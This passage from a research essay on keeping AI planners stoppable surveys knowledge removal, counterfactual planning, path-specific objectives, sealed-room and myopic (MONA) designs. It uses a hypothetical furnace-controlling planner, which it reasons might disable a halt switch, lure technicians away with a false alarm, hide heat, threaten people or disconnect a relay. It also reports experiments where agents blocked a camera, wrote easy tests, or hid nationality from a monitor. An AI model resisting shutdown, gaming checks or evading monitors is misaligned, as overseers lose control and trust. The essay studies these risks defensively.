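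The experiments also suggest a better definition of absence, under which a model that lacks some knowledge should need as much training to acquire it as a model that never saw the material. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a model that never saw the material as its standard. Researchers made models forget a tenth of their dataset, then retrained them on a random tenth of the forgotten part. With one unlearning objective, the paper's method kept the model close to the standard throughout retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds that methods should be compared from the same starting accuracy, since a method that forgets less has less to regain.

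A planner that has never seen its overseers is hard to find. Developers could train one in generated worlds without halts, then compare how many halts it and the barred planner each need before they predict the next one well. This comparison doesn't depend on knowing how a planner stores its knowledge, so it avoids the dilemma over the adversary. However, it can show only that the barred planner starts out ignorant of its overseers, since both planners would eventually learn to predict halts.

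### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers could instead decide in advance where a network will store forbidden knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small share of a 254-million-parameter language model for biology, including 64 of the 4,096 processing units in one component of each layer. They trained the model on English Wikipedia and let the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text, change only the reserved parameters. They switched those parameters off for a tenth of the other text, so the rest of the network learned to work without them, and trained the whole network on the remainder. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

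Shilov and colleagues then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text and counted the steps until it performed as well on biology as a model trained on everything.

| How developers kept biology out | Steps to regain it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training, by a method called RMU | 50 |
| Deleting the biology articles before training | 325 |
| Also deleting medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
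| Confining biology to reserved parameters and removing them | 350 |

The confined model therefore resisted for as long as one that never saw the biology articles or their nearest neighbors. It learned general subjects slightly less efficiently, and Shilov and colleagues estimated the loss at 5–6% of the training computation. They also found that its slightly weaker general performance may explain some of its resistance.

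The result most relevant to overseers comes from a smaller experiment on labeling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled text. Once the network had begun to store Spanish in the reserved parameters, unlabeled Spanish mostly changed those parameters too. The leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A filter has no such protection, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

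This would help with the furnaces, where technicians leave traces everywhere and developers could label only a few. They might label the 20 hours with halts and hope that the planner would store the other signs of technicians in the same reserved part. That seems much less likely than with Spanish, which differs from English in almost every word. A warm-room hour without a halt looks like any other hour of firing, and a halted furnace cools by the same physics as one that has lost power. If the planner stored all of this in the reserved part, removing that part would also remove useful knowledge of cooling.

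Developers could at least measure how well the confinement worked, because one training run gives them the planner both with and without its reserved part. If removing that part made the planner much worse at predicting halts but no worse at predicting density, the knowledge was mostly in the reserved part. If the planner still predicted halts well, some of the knowledge was outside it.

Shilov and colleagues caution that their models are tiny by current standards and that they measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do. They also expect that, as with filtering, a model could still use the missing facts if someone supplied them in a prompt. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a related method for existing models built from many sub-networks, or "experts". It trains selected experts on dangerous material and the original ones on everything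 else, so that the dangerous knowledge in the original experts decays and developers can remove the selected ones.

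## Can the planner be kept from acting on what its world model contains?

Developers who can't be sure that a planner lacks a model of its overseers can let it have one and keep that model from influencing its choices. The furnace planner would then predict halts as well as it could but have no reason to prevent them. Researchers have proposed several designs for this, all of which aim to remove the planner's reasons to resist but do little to limit its ability to do so.

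### Planning in an edited world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) distinguishes the learning world, where a system acts and learns, from the planning world, the model in which it compares actions. An ordinary planner makes its planning world as accurate as it can. A counterfactual planner learns an accurate model, makes a deliberately wrong copy, finds the best action in the copy, and takes that action in reality.

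In Holtman's stop-button design, pressing the button switches the real system from go mode to stop mode, and from then on it does nothing. The planning world has no modes, so pressing the button there doesn't change the planner's predicted actions, and the planner gains nothing by preventing a press.

For the furnaces, the learned model might split the next state $s'$ by whether a halt occurs:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = (1 - h)\,P(s' \mid s, a, \text{no halt}) + h\,P(s' \mid s, a, \text{halt}),$$

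where $h$ is the chance of a halt. The edited copy sets $h$ to zero. In the 100-step task, the planner then has no reason to disable the switch. The edit gives a planner with an explicit world model the indifference that Q-learning gets from its learning rule. It also has the same drawback, because the planner keeps running hot and the technicians have to keep halting it.

Holtman argues that even a very clever planner would not act to protect its real score on the grounds that its planning world is false, because the agent in the planning world and the real system are separate. Only the agent in the planning world has the objective, and the real system just carries out the action that the calculation returns. That is correct for a system built to this specification. It is less reassuring for a neural network that developers train directly on real sample counts, because such a network may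 have no separate planning world to edit.

The edit also has to cover every kind of halt. Holtman's button acts on the system's own commands, so its designers know exactly where it enters. The technicians here cut the power to a furnace, and they have also installed a gas valve. Suppose the designers remove power cuts from the copy but forget the valve, which has a 1% chance of ending the run at each step. Leaving the valve alone is worth 63 points, and spending five steps blocking it is worth 90. Resistance scores higher whenever the halt rate left in the copy is above about 0.12% per step. If all kinds of halt together have a 2% chance per step, the edit has to catch about 94% of them.

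How hard this is depends on whether designers can read the world model. Holtman calls a readable model, such as a list of objects and their positions, a white box. Designers could delete anything from it, including a weapon that people might need against the system. In a nearly black-box model, designers know what the predicted sensor readings mean and little else. To remove halts, they would have to find where a network represents them, which is as hard as finding where it represents the technicians. They might instead train a network to store its knowledge of halts in removable parameters, as Shilov and colleagues did with knowledge of biology. They could then predict with the whole network and give the planner the reduced one, though any knowledge of halts that leaked into the other parameters would still affect the planner.

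### People in the edited world

Removing the button's effect from a planner's calculations still leaves the people who might press it in its world model. Holtman imagines a system that makes paperclips and calculates that it could make more by threatening people until they help. If its model of people is accurate, it will also predict that threats work better once it has blocked access to the button. It would then block access even though a press would not directly count against its goal.

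The route through threats requires a fairly good human model, so a ban on human modeling would complement the edit. The edit removes the planner's direct reason to resist, which it can have with only a halt rate in its model, and the ban removes the route through threats. If the ban fails, overseers have to reach the button first in every race for it that the planner can foresee.

Holtman adds a second interlock that stops the system when its expected score exceeds a limit, mainly to guard against a sudden growth in its power. This interlock could also catch some schemes against people. If the furnace planner normally expects about 100 points and the limit is 120, a plan expected to score 300 would stop the system, but a deception that raised the expected score by 5% would not.

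The edit can also cause problems. Holtman describes earlier simulations of an agent with an input terminal that people could use to correct its objective. The planning world left out the terminal's effect, so the people in it could not correct the agent and ended up attacking it. A planner that expects such an attack could prepare for it in reality, where the terminal works and people have no reason to attack.

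### Who looks after the switch?

Holtman defines a planner as indifferent to a variable if replacing the variable with anything else leaves the planner's expected score unchanged. An indifferent planner has no reason to break the stop button or to keep it working. In Holtman's example, the agent is indifferent to the signal from its input terminal but can still use the terminal's parts as scrap metal for paperclips.

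The furnace planner could do something similar. Suppose the halt relay draws power that the furnaces could use, and that disconnecting it takes one step and raises output by 2% afterward. The planner expects 99 × 1.02 ≈ 101 points from disconnecting it and 100 from leaving it alone, so it disconnects the relay even though it is indifferent to halts. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and provide cheaper parts nearby. In the laboratory, engineers could give the relay its own power supply. They would need to anticipate each such incentive, and the planner would have no reason to tell them if the relay began to stick.

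If the planner installs a simple controller to run the furnaces overnight, halting the planner does not halt the controller. Holtman says that the general problem of stopping such sub-agents is unsolved. *Human Control* (2023) sets a stricter standard than indifference. It requires a system to obey shutdown requests, make sure they reach its sub-agents, and ensure that the human asks for shutdown when it is needed. Even a system that meets this standard can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the linings would crack whenever the furnaces cooled without the planner's control, the technicians would rarely want to halt it.

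Designers could instead penalize tampering. Holtman proposes surrounding sensitive equipment with sensors and setting the penalty for any breach at 200 times $B$, the most the planner could gain by tampering. Even a plan with a 99% chance of going undetected then has an expected penalty of $2B$, so it isn't worth trying.

Technicians would set off sensors around a relay, though, whenever they came to use it. The planner would lose points each time, which would give it a reason to keep them away. Holtman warns that a very high penalty encourages the agent to build defenses around the protected zone, which might endanger bystanders. He suggests adding a decoy button that gives more reward than tampering could and has a smaller penalty for approaching it. A planner that learned to fool the sensors would press the decoy first, which would trigger a shutdown.

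### Effects that don't count

Holtman's edit removes halts from the calculation. Another approach keeps them in but gives the planner no credit for influencing certain things. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, which show an agent's decision, its reward and the relevant variables between them, with arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read from such a diagram which variables an agent can have an incentive to observe or control. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable when a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its reward.

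In the laboratory, the planner's settings affect the temperature, which affects the number of good samples. The settings also affect where the technicians are, which affects halts and therefore the number of samples. The planner can earn points through either causal path.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed cutting the second kind of chain for any variable they call "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Let $Z$ be that variable, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar{a}$ a default action. An ordinary agent maximizes the first quantity below, and theirs maximizes the second:

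$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})].$$

$Z_a$ is the value that $Z$ takes if the agent does $a$, and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the value it would have taken under the default. In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person stands on the short path. Pushing the person into the river and taking the short path gives a reward of 10, and taking the long path gives a reward of 1. When the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent takes the long path. If something other than the agent puts the person in the river, the agent takes the short path.

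Suppose technicians are near the furnaces half the time and halt every hot run they see. A hot run is then worth five samples on average and a cooler one eight. The planner could also lure the technicians to the far end of the building with a false alarm. This would lose it one sample but make a hot run worth nine after that loss, so an ordinary planner does it. If the technicians' whereabouts are delicate, the planner calculates as if they would still be nearby half the time after the alarm, values the lure and hot run together at four, and chooses the cooler run. But if it sees that the technicians have left for a meeting, it runs hot, because the method only stops it from sending them away.

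The planner's behavior depends heavily on which variable the designers protect. Suppose they protect the state of the switch. In the 100-step task, the planner then assumes the switch would still work even if disabled, so it values disabling the switch at 39 points and leaving it alone at 43. It still counts halts as losses, so it prefers cooler runs, as the technicians want, which is an advantage over Holtman's edit. But it can still gain by hiding the heat from the technicians, because that influences their decision and not the switch. If the designers protect the technicians' decision instead, the planner gains nothing by hiding the heat, but it also gains nothing by running cooler to avoid a halt.

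Designers also have to name the variable in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. The furnace log has no column for technicians, and the planner may represent them only as a learned hidden cause mixed up with the warmth of the room. Farquhar and colleagues note that when part of the delicate state is unobserved, the agent can't calculate the objective itself, but designers who know that state can. The laboratory's managers have the staff schedule, so they could calculate the scores during training. Those scores would carry information about the staff into a system that was supposed to learn nothing about people.

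Designers would also have to estimate what the technicians would have done under the default. Farquhar and colleagues showed that experiments alone cannot measure this beyond a single step. They suggested simulating a trusted default policy, forecasting how the variable usually changes, or assuming that it does not change.

Removing the incentive does not prevent accidents. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated service that recommended articles to users, whose tastes shifted toward whatever they saw. The method slowed this drift without noticeably reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. So the approach is safe only if the protected variable is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. A furnace planner with no reason to reassure the technicians might still produce readings so smooth that the technicians stopped checking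 the linings.

### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, instead limited what a system can gain by influencing the world. Their design puts a computer and a human operator in a sealed room. The computer prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the system receives no reward for any remaining steps. The system chooses actions only for the current episode's reward, so anything it persuaded the operator to do outside would happen too late to earn it reward.

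This design doesn't depend on the system being ignorant of people. Cohen and colleagues say a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without ever observing it. Their design also includes a second person, a mentor, who takes over for some episodes, and the system keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves.

The system's beliefs about its rewards are still a problem. It may infer that its reward is the number the operator gives, or whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. Both hypotheses fit the data as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second, the system could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number.

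Cohen and colleagues ruled out the second kind of hypothesis by penalizing memory. A world model that uses $\ell$ cells of memory during an episode gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model in which rewards depend on the outside world has to track that world during the episode, while one in which they depend only on the room can postpone this until the episode is over, when memory use isn't penalized. With $\beta = 1/2$, a model that needs 50 extra cells has a prior weight $2^{50}$ times smaller, and that ratio doesn't change if both models predict events in the room equally well.

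The argument assumes that any sufficiently accurate model linking rewards to outside events needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. Cohen and colleagues offered modest evidence for the general idea that modeling larger systems takes more memory. Memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of learning tasks.

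Their theorem states that as the memory penalty grows more severe, the probability that the system eventually settles permanently on harmless world models approaches 1. They call a world model harmless, or "benign", if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the system's actions in that episode caused. The theorem assumes that the true world is among the system's hypotheses and that nobody tampers with the computer, and it gives no date by which the system becomes safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which presents the same result, gives only informal reasons to expect safety before then, chiefly that the system should quickly learn that it earns no reward once the door opens. The algorithm also has to consider every computable world, so no real computer could run it.

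In a ceramics laboratory, the system could not run the furnaces. It could propose firing recipes to an engineer in the room, who would have to score them before anyone tried them. Cohen and colleagues admit that this rewards convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, unless the engineer can tell the difference. They think people could safely correct such deception by trial and error because the system has no goals outside the room. Within an episode, the system also has a reason to keep the engineer from leaving early, because an early exit would forfeit the remaining rewards. It therefore still has an incentive to resist being stopped, but the room limits its possible gain to the rewards left in that episode.

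### Looking only a short way ahead

A simpler restriction limits how far ahead the planner looks. In the 100-step task, a planner that considers only the next 30 steps expects 22.7 points from leaving the switch alone and 22.6 from disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. At 31 steps, it disables the switch. Holtman describes such a planner and notes that people could also exploit its short-sightedness in a conflict. Looking only a short way ahead also severely limits the planner's usefulness. If a step is an hour and a firing takes 40 hours, the 30-step planner never counts the finished samples and has no reason to start a firing.

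To recover some of the lost foresight, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had overseers supply it. Sebastian Farquhar is also the first author of the path-specific proposal, and the senior author is Rohin Shah. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards also shape the choice of earlier actions. MONA leaves them out, so the agent learns long plans only insofar as an overseer approves each step. Farquhar and colleagues proved that when a MONA agent acts, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

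One of their three experiments closely resembles the case of a planner that can disable its overseer. In a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera's view with a box. Agents that optimized over long horizons learned to do this, but agents that optimized only the next step did not. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the released data for a neural-network version of the task. By the end of ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA, it did not cheat and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

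The other experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two-step tasks. In one, it wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, which raised its measured score but made its programs worse. MONA lowered the measured score and improved the programs. In the other, the model summarized a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the data, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the summary's tone, which the monitor did not detect. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

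MONA fails if the approval depends on the action's outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made afterward, the hidden signals came back. In the laboratory, an engineer who scores each setting by running the furnaces for the rest of the week and counting the samples would score disconnecting the relay highly. The engineer has to judge beforehand whether each setting makes sense.

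Such judgments are expensive and take skill. In the grid experiment, the approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with two trained classifiers, one predicting whether the agent would behave as intended and the other whether it would cheat. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The result shows little about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat.

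Farquhar and colleagues state several other limits of MONA. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as making a human rater believe an action will turn out well. It removes only the incentive that training would create, so a model that already had its own aims could still pursue them. It also gives up good strategies that overseers don't understand, such as AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a mistake. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA.

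### Comparing the designs

The table sets these designs beside the restrictions on data and representation, according to the step of the argument that each one targets.

| Design | Step it targets | If the planner models people anyway | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding data | Traces reach the data | No protection | The planner knows less about real problems |
| Restricting representations | The planner infers a hidden cause or an agent | No protection | It predicts poorly wherever people have an influence |
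| Counterfactual planning | Reasons to resist | The direct reason stays gone, but it may threaten people | It learns nothing from halts, and designers need a model they can edit |
| Path-specific objectives | Reasons to resist | Only the named variables have protection | Designers must estimate what overseers would have done |
| Sealed room | Reasons to resist that reach beyond an episode | It may deceive the operator, but gains nothing outside | It can't work in the outside world during an episode, and the algorithm is impractical |
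| One-step training with approval | Reasons for plans of several steps | It may persuade the approver within one step | It learns only plans that the approver understands |

Designs that target the planner's reasons to resist do not depend on its ignorance, so they keep some value after a ban on human modeling has failed. But the ban makes some of them harder to build. Holtman's edit fits the ban best because designers need to name only halts, not the people who cause them. Path-specific objectives also fit if the protected variable is a switch, but protecting the technicians' whereabouts or decisions requires putting the technicians into the training process. MONA needs an overseer to judge every step, and by Shah's earlier argument, a physics system would learn much more about people from that feedback than from having its results scored.

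Human models could help developers check whether these designs work, because finding out whether a planner might threaten or deceive the technicians would require predicting how the technicians would respond. Developers could keep the human model in a separate system that the planner cannot read, but each time they changed the planner because of a warning from that system, they would pass a little of the model's information about people to the planner.
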